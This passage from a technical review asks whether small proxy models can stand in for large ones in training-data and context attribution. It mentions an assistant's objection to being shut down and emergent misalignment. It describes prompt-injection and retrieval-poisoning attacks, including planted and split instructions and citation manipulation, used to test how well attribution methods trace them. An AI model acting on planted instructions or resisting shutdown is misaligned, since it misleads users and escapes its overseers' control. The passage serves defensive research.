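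A small model may therefore still be a useful proxy even if it performs poorly on a task. If it fails to produce the answer that a researcher wants to attribute to training data, the researcher can supply that answer and compute the model's loss and gradients on it.

### Agreement on averages and on single questions

Attribution usually concerns a single output, but the correlations above use the loss averaged over a whole test set. Averaging can hide most of the disagreement between two models on individual outputs.

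Suppose a change of training set shifts the loss on each question by the sum of two amounts. One is common to all questions and both models, and the other is specific to the question and the model. Across training sets, let the common shift have a standard deviation of 1 and the specific shift a standard deviation of 3. The two models' losses on a single question then correlate at only 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1. If the specific shifts are independent, averaging over 100 questions cuts their variance from 9 to 0.09 and raises the correlation to 1/1.09, or 0.92. The small model can therefore predict changes in the large model's average loss well, even though it predicts changes on any single question poorly.

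Khaddaj and colleagues also compared the models on individual questions. On HellaSwag, the small model's losses correlated highly with the reference model's for the great majority of questions. Agreement was weaker on SQuAD. These results are stronger evidence than the averages, but they still show only the effect of replacing an entire training set. Two models could respond alike to a switch from Wikipedia to Markdown files and still depend on different Wikipedia articles.

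### How often the small model picks the better training set

*DataDecide* tests whether small models can guide the choice of training data for a larger one. Magnusson and colleagues trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on 25 training sets with three random seeds. For every pair of training sets, they checked whether the one that was better for a small model was also better for the 1-billion-parameter model, on average over ten tests.

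For about 80% of pairs, the training set that was better for 150-million-parameter models was also better for the largest models. The 25 sets make 300 pairs, so the order differed for about 60, which corresponds to a Kendall's tau of about 0.6. Every model trained on 100 tokens per parameter, so compute grows with the square of model size, and a 150-million-parameter model takes about 2% of the compute of the largest.

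Many of the wrong choices may have done little harm, because some training sets differed only in how strictly the researchers filtered the same web pages. Noise also causes errors. For some training sets, the 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy on most tests varied between runs with a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points. The researchers averaged three runs to reduce this noise.

Other errors may come from real differences between sizes. If one set is better for small models and another for large ones, ranking them at a single small size will give the wrong order for large models. Magnusson and colleagues often saw such crossovers in their curves, but found them hard to tell apart from noise. They also tried eight ways of extrapolating from several small sizes, and none led to better decisions than ranking at a single size with the same compute.

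How well small models predicted the large model's results depended heavily on the test. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, they predicted results with 100,000 times less compute than the large model needed. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, predictions beat chance only when they came from unfinished training runs of the large model. A proxy's success on one task is therefore limited evidence that it will work on another. All the models in *DataDecide* followed one recipe, so the 80% figure applies across model sizes but was not tested across families.

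### Attribution scores from smaller image models

To test attribution itself, Khaddaj and colleagues switched from language models to image classifiers. They trained classifiers of different widths, computed TRAK scores on each, and then computed the linear datamodeling score (LDS) of each set of scores against the losses of the largest classifier.

On ImageNet, the largest model's own scores had an LDS of 0.21, and scores from models about 1,000 times smaller had one of 0.19, about a tenth lower. On CIFAR-10, a smaller collection of photographs, the LDS fell sharply only when the proxy was more than 1,000 times smaller than the largest model. In the paper's examples, the highest- and lowest-scoring images also overlapped considerably across model sizes.

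The experiment's design helped the small models. The classifiers differed in width but had the same number of layers, and Khaddaj and colleagues used a scaling rule called μP, which sets initial weights and learning rates so that networks of different widths learn in similar ways. Language models of different sizes usually differ in depth as well. In the same paper, the 125-million-parameter language model has 12 layers and the 760-million-parameter one has 24. In Hong and colleagues' experiments on small networks, increasing depth lowered LDS much more than increasing width did.

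Averaging TRAK scores from eight training runs at each size also helped. The researchers dropped TRAK's confidence factor because it greatly lowered the LDS. Many models gave the correct answer such high probability that the factor came out as zero for many training images. Transferring unmodified TRAK scores from a single run may give worse results.

The low LDS leaves another problem. Two sets of forecasts can predict the same losses about equally badly and still disagree with each other. If their correlations with the measured losses are r₁ and r₂, their correlation with each other can be anywhere in the range

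$$r_1r_2\pm\sqrt{(1-r_1^2)(1-r_2^2)}$$

LDS values of 0.21 and 0.19 are compatible with any correlation from −0.92 to almost 1. The overlap between top images makes correlations near −0.92 implausible, but the similar LDS values do not rule them out.

High agreement could also mean that the two sets share the same errors. TRAK's linear approximation may miss the same effects at every size. Khaddaj and colleagues blame the low LDS partly on weak attribution methods and acknowledge that better ones may behave differently across sizes. A more accurate method might capture effects that occur only in the large model, which would widen the gap between proxy and target.

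### Choosing training data with a smaller model

For language models, Khaddaj and colleagues tested a use of the scores that tolerates more error. They used TRAK to estimate how much each of 80 million texts would help on LAMBADA or SQuAD, then trained a 760-million-parameter model on the texts with the best scores. They computed the scores with models of 125 million, 350 million or 760 million parameters.

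Data selected using models of every size was better than randomly selected data. The improvement held until the proxy took about a quarter of the large model's training compute, which is roughly the gap between the 350-million- and 760-million-parameter models. This gap is much smaller than the factor of 175 in the experiment with ten training sets. The two experiments use different measures, but the contrast makes sense because ranking millions of single texts requires finer distinctions than ranking ten large collections.

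The paper estimates that using the 350-million-parameter model as a proxy instead of the largest model reduced total compute by a factor of only about 2.2. Most of the compute went into gradients for all 80 million texts, which are needed whatever the size of the proxy.

In *LESS*, Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024) tested whether data selected with one model transfers to a model from a different family. They used Llama-2-7B to score about 270,000 fine-tuning examples, kept the top 5% for each benchmark, and trained Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B on them. For comparison, they also used each of these two models to select its own training data. The benchmarks are MMLU (exam questions), TydiQA (questions in nine languages) and BBH (reasoning). The figures are average scores over three runs.

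| Model trained | Test | Random 5% | Chosen with Llama-2-7B | Chosen with the model itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | MMLU | 53.4 | 54.6 | 54.0 |
| Llama-2-13B | TydiQA | 53.0 | 57.5 | 54.6 |
| Llama-2-13B | BBH | 47.0 | 49.9 | 50.6 |
| Mistral-7B | MMLU | 60.0 | 60.6 | 61.8 |
| Mistral-7B | TydiQA | 56.9 | 61.7 | 60.3 |
| Mistral-7B | BBH | 54.5 | 56.0 | 56.0 |

Data chosen with Llama-2-7B beat random data in all six comparisons, by 2.6 points on average, compared with 2.1 points for data chosen with the model being trained. Standard deviations between runs were as high as 2.4 points, so this difference does not show that Llama-2-7B chose better data, but there is no sign that it chose worse data.

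Xia and colleagues explain the transfer with their formula, under which two models will choose the same data if the dot products between the gradients of different examples are roughly equal on both. But a pool of 270,000 examples may contain many similar exercises, so two models could choose different ones and benefit equally. Successful selection is therefore weaker evidence of a shared ranking of training examples than it appears.

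### When transfer failed

Xia and colleagues also tried the Pythia family, whose models range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Their compute was limited, so they used only TydiQA and a single run for each entry.

| Model trained | Random 5% | Chosen with Pythia-14M | Chosen with Pythia-410M | Chosen with Pythia-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 7.8 | 8.7 | 9.4 | 8.8 |
| Pythia-1B | 12.3 | 12.9 | 11.5 | 17.2 |
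| Pythia-6.9B | 27.2 | 27.2 | 28.0 | 30.9 |
| Pythia-12B | 14.9 | 17.7 | 19.4 | 32.6 |
| Llama-2-7B | 52.7 | 48.7 | 53.0 | 51.7 |

Within the Pythia family, data selected by small models was usually at least as good as random data, and Pythia-1B's selections were the best overall. Pythia-14M could not answer any of the questions, but the data it selected still helped Pythia-12B slightly. The largest gain in the table is doubtful because Pythia-12B's training run on random data may have gone badly. It scored 14.9 after that run, below its score without fine-tuning (17.4) and far below the score of the smaller Pythia-6.9B.

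None of the Pythia models was useful for selecting Llama-2-7B's training data. The best of their selections scored 0.3 points above random selection, and the smallest model's scored 4 points below it. Data selected using Llama-2-7B itself gave a score of 56.2. Xia and colleagues conclude that transfer can be unpredictable, particularly between models of very different ability. Data selected using Llama-2-7B worked well for Mistral-7B, so a change of family alone doesn't prevent transfer. But Pythia-1B and Llama-2-7B differ in size, training data and ability as well as family, so the experiment doesn't show which difference mattered.

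The scoring model's stage of training can matter as much as which model is used. LESS normally fine-tunes the scoring model briefly on a random 5% of the data before it computes gradients. When Xia and colleagues skipped this step and used Llama-2-7B to select its own training data, the trained model averaged 46.2 over the three tests, barely above the 46.0 from random selection. With the step, the average was 49.3. Part of the gain came from combining several checkpoints, but a single checkpoint after brief fine-tuning still gave 47.8. Without the brief fine-tuning, Llama-2-7B was thus a worse proxy for its own fine-tuned version than it was for Mistral-7B with that step.

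A selection method must also produce a gain before that gain can transfer to another model. In DATE-LM, LESS did no better than random selection on Llama-3.1-8B, even though the scores came from that same model.

### Newer models and other families

Two studies from 2026 applied scores from one model to another, using more recent models. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* concerns *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained on bad advice in a narrow area starts to behave badly in unrelated areas too. The study scored the training examples on one model, then fine-tuned another model twice, once without the most influential 20% of examples and once without the least influential 20%. A larger difference in bad behaviour between the two versions indicates more useful scores.

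Scores transferred between the Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.1 families, but a model's own scores generally worked best. For Qwen 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, each model's own scores worked better than those from any other model. For Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B, by contrast, scores from other models worked just as well. One possible reason is that the tasks differed. Many different sets of examples may teach a model to answer exam questions, while removing bad behaviour may depend on finding the examples that cause it in that model.

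Within the Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 families, transfer between sizes worked better in one direction than in the other. Similarity between the two models' source rankings can't explain this difference alone, because it is the same in both directions. Some models must therefore produce better scores than others, or respond more strongly when the same examples are missing. Larger scoring models were not consistently better, so a developer can't assume that the largest proxy they can run is the best one.

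Luo and colleagues used EK-FAC scores from OLMo2-1B to choose examples for OLMo2-7B, Qwen3.5-2B and Gemma3-4B, and then rewrote the answers in those examples. The rewriting remained effective on larger models and on other families. Using OLMo2-1B's ranking instead of each model's own sometimes weakened the effect and sometimes strengthened it, depending on the model, the stage of training and whether the researchers rewrote the most helpful or the most harmful examples. Luo and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

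The borrowed ranking sometimes worked better than the target model's own ranking, which is also based on estimates. EK-FAC may be more accurate on a small model than on a large one, which could offset some of the difference between the models. Researchers who treat the target's own ranking as correct would count these cases as failures of the proxy.

*Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) reports that proxies with a similar architecture remain effective at a different size, but that proxies with a different architecture can make attribution substantially worse. This may still be compatible with the successful transfers between Llama, Mistral and Qwen, since these families have very similar transformer layers and switching between them can be a smaller change than switching architectures.

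The same paper found meaningful patterns in attribution scores from language models with random parameters. Part of a source ranking may therefore come from the texts and the architecture rather than from what the model learned. Answer length is a likely example. Xia and colleagues found that examples with short answers tend to have gradients with larger norms, which raises their rank when scores are dot products. Two models' rankings could agree partly because both place short answers higher. Comparing each ranking with one from an untrained model would show how much of the agreement comes from the texts and the architecture.

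### What happens to the top examples for one output

The experiments on data selection measure the combined effect of thousands of examples on a whole task. Khaddaj and colleagues also correlated attribution scores directly between language models with 125 million to 760 million parameters, but those scores estimate each text's effect on an entire test set. An investigator who wants to know why a model wrote a particular sentence usually reads only the top few texts for that sentence, and that short list is much less stable.

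Suppose two models score the same million training examples, the scores follow a bell curve on each model, and the two sets of scores correlate at 0.5. About 24% of the examples in one model's top 5% will also be in the other's, compared with 5% by chance. That may be enough for one model to serve as a proxy for the other when selecting training data. But their top-20 lists will share only about 0.26 examples on average, and usually none, so the proxy can be almost useless for identifying the sources of a single answer.

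Real scores need not follow a bell curve. Grosse and colleagues found that influence has a heavy tail, meaning that a few texts score much higher than they would under a bell curve. If the same texts have extreme scores on both models, the top lists will overlap far more than in this example. That is plausible for a fact that appears on only a few pages. However, Grosse and colleagues also found that the total influence on a typical output is spread over many texts. When no text stands out, small differences between models can reorder the top of the list.

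Grosse and colleagues' comparison of model sizes suggests that the kind of text ranked highest can also change. For the assistant's objection to being shut down, the top texts shared words with the answer on the small model and themes with it on the large one. The comparison used the same answer for both models, written by a separate fine-tuned assistant, so a difference in answers cannot explain the result. They report that larger models generally draw on more abstract similarities, and that for some sophisticated behaviour, sensible patterns appeared only at the largest sizes. This evidence is from 2023, rests mainly on reading examples, and does not include a test of whether the top texts caused the answers.

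The effect of model size may depend on what the output requires. *Under the Influence* (2026) used influence functions to study several features of English grammar in small GPT-2-style models. For reflexives such as "herself", which must refer to the right earlier noun, the influential examples included more related grammatical structures as model size increased. The paper's hypothesis is that the influential examples stay more consistent across sizes for sentences such as "there is a problem", which a model can learn as a simple word pattern. A small proxy model may therefore be adequate for outputs that follow a fixed pattern but misleading for those that require more abstract knowledge. The study used one architecture and one random seed, and it does not establish whether its results hold for larger models.

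For language models of three sizes, Khaddaj and colleagues print samples of the texts rated most helpful for SQuAD. The samples for all three sizes include pages of questions and answers, such as quizzes and lists of frequently asked questions. The samples are drawn at random from each model's highest-rated texts, so they cannot show whether the same pages were rated highly for all three. They do suggest that a small model can be used to identify a type of text that is useful for a larger one. There are exceptions, since the samples of texts rated most *harmful* for the largest model also include a page of questions and answers.

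## Comparisons of context methods on several models

Wang and colleagues ran the same seven context methods on four models from different makers: Llama-3.1-8B (Meta), Qwen-2-7B (Alibaba), GLM-4-9B (Zhipu AI) and Gemma-3-1B (Google). The methods had to find an instruction to give a wrong answer, which was planted at five random places in a long document. Each method returned five passages of 100 words. The table gives the methods' precision on MuSiQue, a set of questions about Wikipedia text, with documents of about 11,000 words.

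| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2-7B | GLM-4-9B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Single-text contribution | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| LIME/ContextCite, 500 calls | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Shapley values, 5 shuffles | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Self-citation | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Input gradient | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.26 |

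Between Llama and GLM, 17 of the 21 pairs of methods keep their order, three reverse, and one is tied on Llama. That gives a tau-b of 0.68. For the other five pairs of models, tau-b is between 0.68 and 0.90, and the average over all six pairs is 0.75.

This agreement comes entirely from the large gaps in the table. TracLLM and single-text contribution score at least 0.88 on every model, LIME and Shapley values score between 0.62 and 0.72, and the other three methods never exceed 0.42. Sixteen of the 21 pairs combine methods from different members of these three groups, and they keep their order on all four models. If the order within each group were random, the expected tau would be 16/21, or 0.76, which is close to the observed values. On average, then, the order within a group on one model does not help predict the order on another.

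The three groups also appear on NarrativeQA (questions about stories) and QMSum (meeting transcripts), so they hold for all 12 combinations of model and dataset. Within the top group, TracLLM does better than single-text contribution in six combinations, worse in three and equally well in three, and the gap is never more than 0.04. TracLLM took between 87 and 645 seconds per output, while single-text contribution took less than six seconds.

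### The weakest methods change places

The three reversed pairs between Llama and GLM all come from the three weakest methods, which rank in opposite orders on the two models. On Llama, self-citation ranks highest of the three, followed by leave-one-out (LOO) and then the input gradient. On GLM, the gradient ranks highest and self-citation lowest. Each model's order is the same on all three datasets, so this is a real difference between the models.

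The gradient's precision changes most between models. A MuSiQue document has about 112 passages, and about six of them contain part of a planted instruction, so picking five passages at random would give a precision of about 0.05. The gradient does no better than random picking on Llama (0.06), but about eight times better on GLM (0.42). Noise from long contexts cannot fully explain this difference, because GLM read documents of the same length.

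The reversal matters little for choosing the best method, since even a score of 0.42 is less than half of what single-text contribution achieves in similar time. But a researcher who tested gradients only on Llama could wrongly conclude that they contain no information about planted instructions.

### Five shuffles or twenty

In the middle group, LIME beats Shapley values on Llama, GLM and Gemma but loses on Qwen. The pattern is fairly consistent across datasets: LIME wins all nine comparisons on the first three models and loses two of three on Qwen. Sampling error is about 0.02 for a precision near 0.67 averaged over 100 documents, so LIME's deficit of 0.08 on Qwen is probably not due to chance.

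But the comparison depends on how much compute each method gets. Wang and colleagues limited Shapley values to five shuffles of the passages to keep the running time close to TracLLM's. With five shuffles, each of five interchangeable copies has a one-in-three chance of getting no credit, so the expected precision is about 0.67 on any model. The measured precision is close to that, between 0.62 and 0.70, so the Shapley row in the table mostly reflects the number of shuffles.

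Increasing the number of shuffles from 5 to 20 raises the precision of Shapley values with Llama on MuSiQue by 0.27, to 0.95, which moves the method from fourth place to first. By comparison, changing the model changes precision on MuSiQue by at most 0.08. With Llama, the extra shuffles also raise precision from 0.71 to 0.93 on NarrativeQA and from 0.79 to 0.98 on QMSum. LIME scores 0.78 and 0.90 on those two datasets. Wang and colleagues tried 20 shuffles only on Llama, but by the same arithmetic, precision should also rise substantially on any model that follows a single copy.

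More compute seems to help LIME less than it helps Shapley values. When Wang and colleagues varied the compute of three methods on ten documents, Shapley values matched TracLLM at a large budget, but LIME still trailed it. They had already raised LIME's calls from ContextCite's default of 64 to 500. Even among 500 random subsets, only about 16 would leave out all five copies. The other subsets are also informative if the model's output probability keeps rising with each extra copy, but they add little if one copy pushes it close to 1. Qwen may be closer to the second case, but nobody has checked.

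The extra shuffles are slow on long documents. Shapley values with 20 shuffles took an estimated 18 times as long as TracLLM on a single 40,000-word context. Developers could therefore reasonably choose different methods for the same model, depending on how long their prompts are.

### What five copies reward

LOO ranks low on all four models largely because the attack uses interchangeable copies, the case where single-text contribution works and LOO fails.

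With a single planted instruction, LOO should do very well, because removing the passage that contains it removes the cause. Shapley values would also need far fewer shuffles, since the planted passage would get credit in every one. The three groups in the table might then largely disappear. Wang and colleagues varied the number of copies for single-text contribution and TracLLM on Llama, but not for plain LOO. They also tested *poisoned documents*, texts containing false claims that an attacker adds to the database an assistant searches. The recall figures below are averaged over three datasets for each kind of attack.

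| Planted texts | Single-text, instructions | TracLLM, instructions | Single-text, poisoned documents | TracLLM, poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

The two methods tie with five copies of an instruction, but TracLLM leads by nine points with one copy. For poisoned documents, its lead grows from three points with five copies to 14 with one. The comparison on four models always used five copies, so it could not have revealed this difference. An attacker who can edit only one web page will plant one text, so the four-model table is a poor guide to that case.

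Wang and colleagues ran TracLLM's search with LOO, single-text contribution or Shapley values as its only scoring method, using one, three and five copies. No method was consistently best. This is some indirect evidence that LOO can compete in some of these settings, at least when it scores groups of passages.

ContextCite also did much better with one planted text. Cohen-Wang and colleagues inserted a single malicious text into each context and found that ContextCite ranked it first in more than 95% of cases. On Llama-3-8B, it did so for 90 of 91 successful attacks. The Phi-3-mini tests used only 20 handwritten attacks and 22 produced by an optimisation algorithm. The gap between 95% and 0.72 is what one would expect from a method that does worse with repeated text, but the number of copies may not explain all of it, because the contexts and attacks also differed from those of Wang and colleagues.

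The planted instructions also make the task easier for methods that match words, because each instruction contains the question and the wrong answer word for word. Wang and colleagues ranked passages by their similarity to the output, using a separate OpenAI embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. This reached a precision of 0.72 on MuSiQue, the same as LIME's score on Llama. A method can evidently reach the middle of this table without measuring how the passages influenced the model that wrote the answer.

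### Poisoned documents and attention

*AttnTrace* comes from the same research group and compares ten methods on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2-7B. For planted instructions, it reprints the earlier results for the seven methods above, including the running times, so these are not an independent replication. It adds three methods that use attention weights: the plain average, AT2 (which learns a coefficient for each attention head) and its own method, AttnTrace. It also adds results for Qwen on poisoned documents, where the model received 50 retrieved texts per question and the attacker had added five false ones to the database. The table gives precision on the NQ, HotpotQA and MS MARCO question sets.

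| Method | Llama, NQ | Llama, HotpotQA | Llama, MS MARCO | Qwen, NQ | Qwen, HotpotQA | Qwen, MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnTrace | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| TracLLM | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Single-text contribution | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Plain attention | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| LIME/ContextCite | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
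| Shapley values, 10 shuffles | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Self-citation | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| AT2 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Input gradient | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Tau-b between the two models' rankings is 0.66 on NQ, 0.64 on HotpotQA and 0.61 on MS MARCO. Most of the disagreement comes from self-citation, which depends on the model's own ability to cite its sources. It ranks seventh on Llama and second on Qwen on all three datasets, and accounts for five of the seven reversed pairs on each. Without it, tau-b would be between 0.81 and 0.86.

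For poisoned documents, AttnTrace scores highest on both models, 0.05 to 0.15 above the next method, so the recommendation to use it carries over from Llama to Qwen. The recommendation is less certain for planted instructions. On MuSiQue, AttnTrace scores higher than TracLLM on Llama (0.99 to 0.94) but slightly lower on Qwen (0.93 to 0.94). On the other two datasets, the methods are within 0.01 of each other on both models.

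The two papers also allow a rough comparison by size, since each tested its own method on the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1 with three copies of the instruction. On the 8B model, precision was 0.69 for AttnTrace and 0.63 for TracLLM. On the 70B model, it was 0.64 for AttnTrace and 0.65 for TracLLM. The 70B model followed the attack 69% of the time in one paper and 77% in the other, so the two methods did not trace exactly the same outputs. Still, AttnTrace has a clear advantage with planted instructions only on Llama-3.1-8B, which is also the model the researchers used to study its settings.

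**Changing the task can reverse the ranking of two methods even when changing the model does not.** For planted instructions, AT2 beats plain attention on both models and all three datasets, by 0.04 to 0.16. For poisoned documents, plain attention scores higher in five of the six comparisons, by 0.24 on one dataset, and ties in the other. Switching between Llama and Qwen never reverses the order. This fits the suggestion in *AttnTrace* that the useful attention heads depend on the task.

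Across all ten methods, it is harder to say whether the model or the task affects the ranking more. Taking MuSiQue as the example for planted instructions and NQ as the example for poisoned documents, the rankings on Llama and Qwen have a tau-b of 0.74 for planted instructions and 0.66 for poisoned documents. The rankings on the two tasks have a tau-b of 0.80 with Llama but only 0.46 with Qwen, where self-citation moves from the bottom of the ranking to second place.

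AttnTrace also loses its lead when compared on Llama, in an appendix, with RAGOrigin, a method designed to find poisoned documents in retrieval systems. RAGOrigin scored 0.99, 0.97 and 0.97 on the three datasets in the table, slightly better than AttnTrace, and took about half the time. But RAGOrigin scores each text independently. When the researchers split an instruction into four parts that produce the output only when combined, RAGOrigin's precision was about 0.33 on three datasets, while AttnTrace's was between 0.78 and 0.84. The better choice depends on whether the attacker's texts work alone or in combination.

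### Self-citation and model strength

The precision figures only partly support the expectation that self-citation improves with more capable models.

| Model that cites | MuSiQue | NarrativeQA | QMSum | NQ | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | not run | not run | not run |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
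| GLM-4-9B | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.20 | not run | not run | not run |
| GPT-4o | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

The first three datasets contain planted instructions, and the last three contain poisoned documents. GPT-4o cited sources for answers that Llama had written, while the other models cited sources for their own.

The smallest model almost never finds a planted instruction, and GPT-4o finds them far more often than the models in between. On the same answers, replacing Llama with GPT-4o raises MuSiQue precision from 0.22 to 0.74, which would put self-citation just above LIME. But Qwen does worse than Llama on planted instructions and much better on poisoned documents, where it also scores higher than GPT-4o. Qwen is not necessarily better at citing, since the two models were citing sources for different answers. Still, these results show that a general ranking of model strength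 is a poor predictor of how well self-citation works.

Results may differ between the tasks because a citation normally points to evidence. A document with a false claim looks like evidence for the answer, so a model that searches for support will find it. An instruction to output certain words causes the answer without supporting it. The instruction tests also gave the models more passages to choose from, typically over a hundred, compared with 50 for poisoned documents.

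GPT-4o's citations of poisoned documents score about as well as TracLLM does on Llama, with 0.88 against 0.80 on HotpotQA and 0.01 less on each of the other two datasets. But an attacker can manipulate citations of both poisoned documents and planted instructions. Wang and colleagues put a false passage number before each planted instruction and added a request to cite the passage by that number. GPT-4o's precision fell from 0.74 to 0.56 on MuSiQue and from 0.83 to 0.57 on QMSum. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may cite better or resist such requests, so the rank of self-citation is probably the most outdated part of these comparisons.

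The task can also change which method ranks higher when citations are meant to support an answer rather than explain what caused it. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared citing while writing with adding citations afterwards, almost entirely on Llama-3.1-8B. Adding them afterwards was more accurate on one set of questions (42% against 21%) but less accurate on a set of claims to verify (75% against 94%).

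### Ordinary questions

Most uses of context attribution involve prompts that nobody has attacked. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested such prompts on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, with up to 1,000 examples each from TyDi QA (questions about a Wikipedia article), HotpotQA and a set of news articles to summarise. Each source was a single sentence. For every sentence of a response, they ran the removal test with the top one, three and five sources and computed the linear datamodeling score (LDS).

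ContextCite matched or beat plain attention, the input gradient, leave-one-out (LOO) and text similarity on both models, even with only 32 model calls. This held on three datasets, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The next-best method differed between the models, as plain attention came close to ContextCite only on Llama.

*AttnTrace* also found that the quality of plain attention depends strongly on the model. Plain attention's precision on planted instructions was 0.12 to 0.20 lower on Qwen than on Llama, depending on the dataset. This is the closest these comparisons come to an independent replication, since two research groups reached the same finding with different tasks and measures. The effect may be specific to some tasks, because plain attention scored about the same on both models with poisoned documents.

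ContextCite's own evaluation partly favours it, because it fits its scores to the effects of random removals and LDS tests scores against the same kind of data. The removal test is more neutral, but when it removes only one source, no method can beat LOO, because LOO ranks sources by the quantity the test measures. Yet LOO found only about a fifth of the planted passages when there were five copies. On ordinary prompts, LOO's main drawback is the number of calls it needs. A TyDi QA article has 166 sentences on average, so LOO needs about 167 calls, while ContextCite can use 32.

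These results don't show how TracLLM or AttnTrace would rank on ordinary questions. Wang and colleagues tested TracLLM on unattacked questions from NQ, where GPT-4o-mini judged that 77% of its top-ranked texts supported Llama's answer. However, they ran no other method on those questions, and the test measured whether the texts supported the answer, not whether they influenced it.

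## Explaining one model's use of its prompt with another model

A proxy model can explain how a target model used its prompt only if both models rank the passages similarly. Researchers have tested whether they do by running leave-one-out (LOO) on both models and comparing the scores.

### AttriBoT's shortcuts

Exact LOO is slow on a large model because every passage needs its own run. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) approximates it for Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B by combining several shortcuts, each with its own error. Its scores measure drops in log-probability rather than in probability.

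Caching is the safest way to speed up leave-one-out (LOO) because it changes the scores only through rounding. A transformer's internal values for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so removing sentence 30 leaves the values for the first 29 sentences unchanged, and the model can reuse them. This made LOO about 1.6 times faster in practice.

Another shortcut scores paragraphs by removing them, keeps those with the highest scores, and then scores their sentences the same way. This can discard an influential sentence along with its paragraph, for instance when another paragraph also states the answer. It also scores the remaining sentences without the discarded text, which may change how much the model relies on them. On HotpotQA, a paragraph's score correlated at 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' scores, so influential sentences should rarely get lost, but this correlation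 doesn't measure the effect of the missing text.

Using a smaller proxy model saves the most computation. The target generates the response, and the proxy computes the probabilities from the same prompt and response. This is the only shortcut whose error depends on whether two models use a prompt in similar ways. To reduce that error, the proxy can be used only to shortlist sentences, which the target then scores.

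The speed-ups below follow from the paper's formulas for a typical HotpotQA prompt, with 41 sentences in ten paragraphs.

| Shortcut for Llama-3.1-70B | Measured agreement | Speed-up in theory |
|---|---|---|
| Caching | Same scores, apart from rounding | 2 times |
| Paragraphs first, keeping two of ten | 0.97, paragraph scores against summed sentence scores | About 4 times |
| 8B proxy | 0.94, proxy's scores against the target's | About 9 times |
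| 1B proxy | 0.88, proxy's scores against the target's | About 70 times |
| 8B proxy shortlists ten sentences | Shortlist contains 85% of the target's most influential sentences | About 6 times |

Together, the shortcuts make LOO over 300 times faster, according to the paper's summary. Most of the speedup comes from using very small proxy models, which also add the most error.

Liu and colleagues judge the combined methods by *mean average precision*, which measures how close to the top the approximation ranks the sentences with exceptionally high scores on the target. They identify these sentences with a statistical test for outliers. If there are two such sentences and the approximation ranks them first and third, the average precision for that prompt is (1/1 + 2/3)/2, or 0.83. The values, which the paper plots but does not tabulate, fall as the proxy shrinks, though small proxies still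 beat many other methods that need far more compute. With Qwen-2.5-72B as the target and Qwen proxies of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the trade-off between speed and accuracy on HotpotQA was nearly the same as for Llama.

Plain attention was the exception, with a mean average precision about ten points higher on Qwen-2.5-72B than on Llama-3.1-70B. But in the *AttnTrace* tests with planted instructions, it did worse on the smaller Qwen model than on the smaller Llama, so model family alone doesn't predict where plain attention works.

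Liu and colleagues also tried proxies from other families. They used Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B for the Llama target, and Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B for the Qwen target. These proxies were still useful, but somewhat less accurate than ones trained on the same data as the target or distilled from it (trained to imitate its outputs).

Even a correlation of 0.94 can come from a single sentence. Suppose one of 41 sentences scores 25 on both models, and the other 40 have random scores with a standard deviation of 1 that are unrelated between the models. The correlation is then about 0.94, although the models agree only on the top sentence. That is enough to find the main source of an answer, but not to find which other passages contributed.

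### When two models should agree

Suppose only one passage in the prompt gives the year a bridge opened, and neither model learned the year in training. Removing that passage makes the year improbable under any model that can extract it from the text, so ranking passages by the effect of removing them should put that passage first for both models.

Now suppose the target learned the year in training and the proxy didn't. Removing the passage lowers the log-probability of the answer from −0.1 to −0.2 on the target and from −0.3 to −5 on the proxy. The passage therefore gets a score of 4.7 on the proxy but only 0.1 on the target, which may be no larger than the accidental effect of removing any other sentence. Mean average precision cannot detect that the proxy overstates the target's use of the passage, because a prompt without outlying scores on the target has no sentences for the proxy to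 recover.

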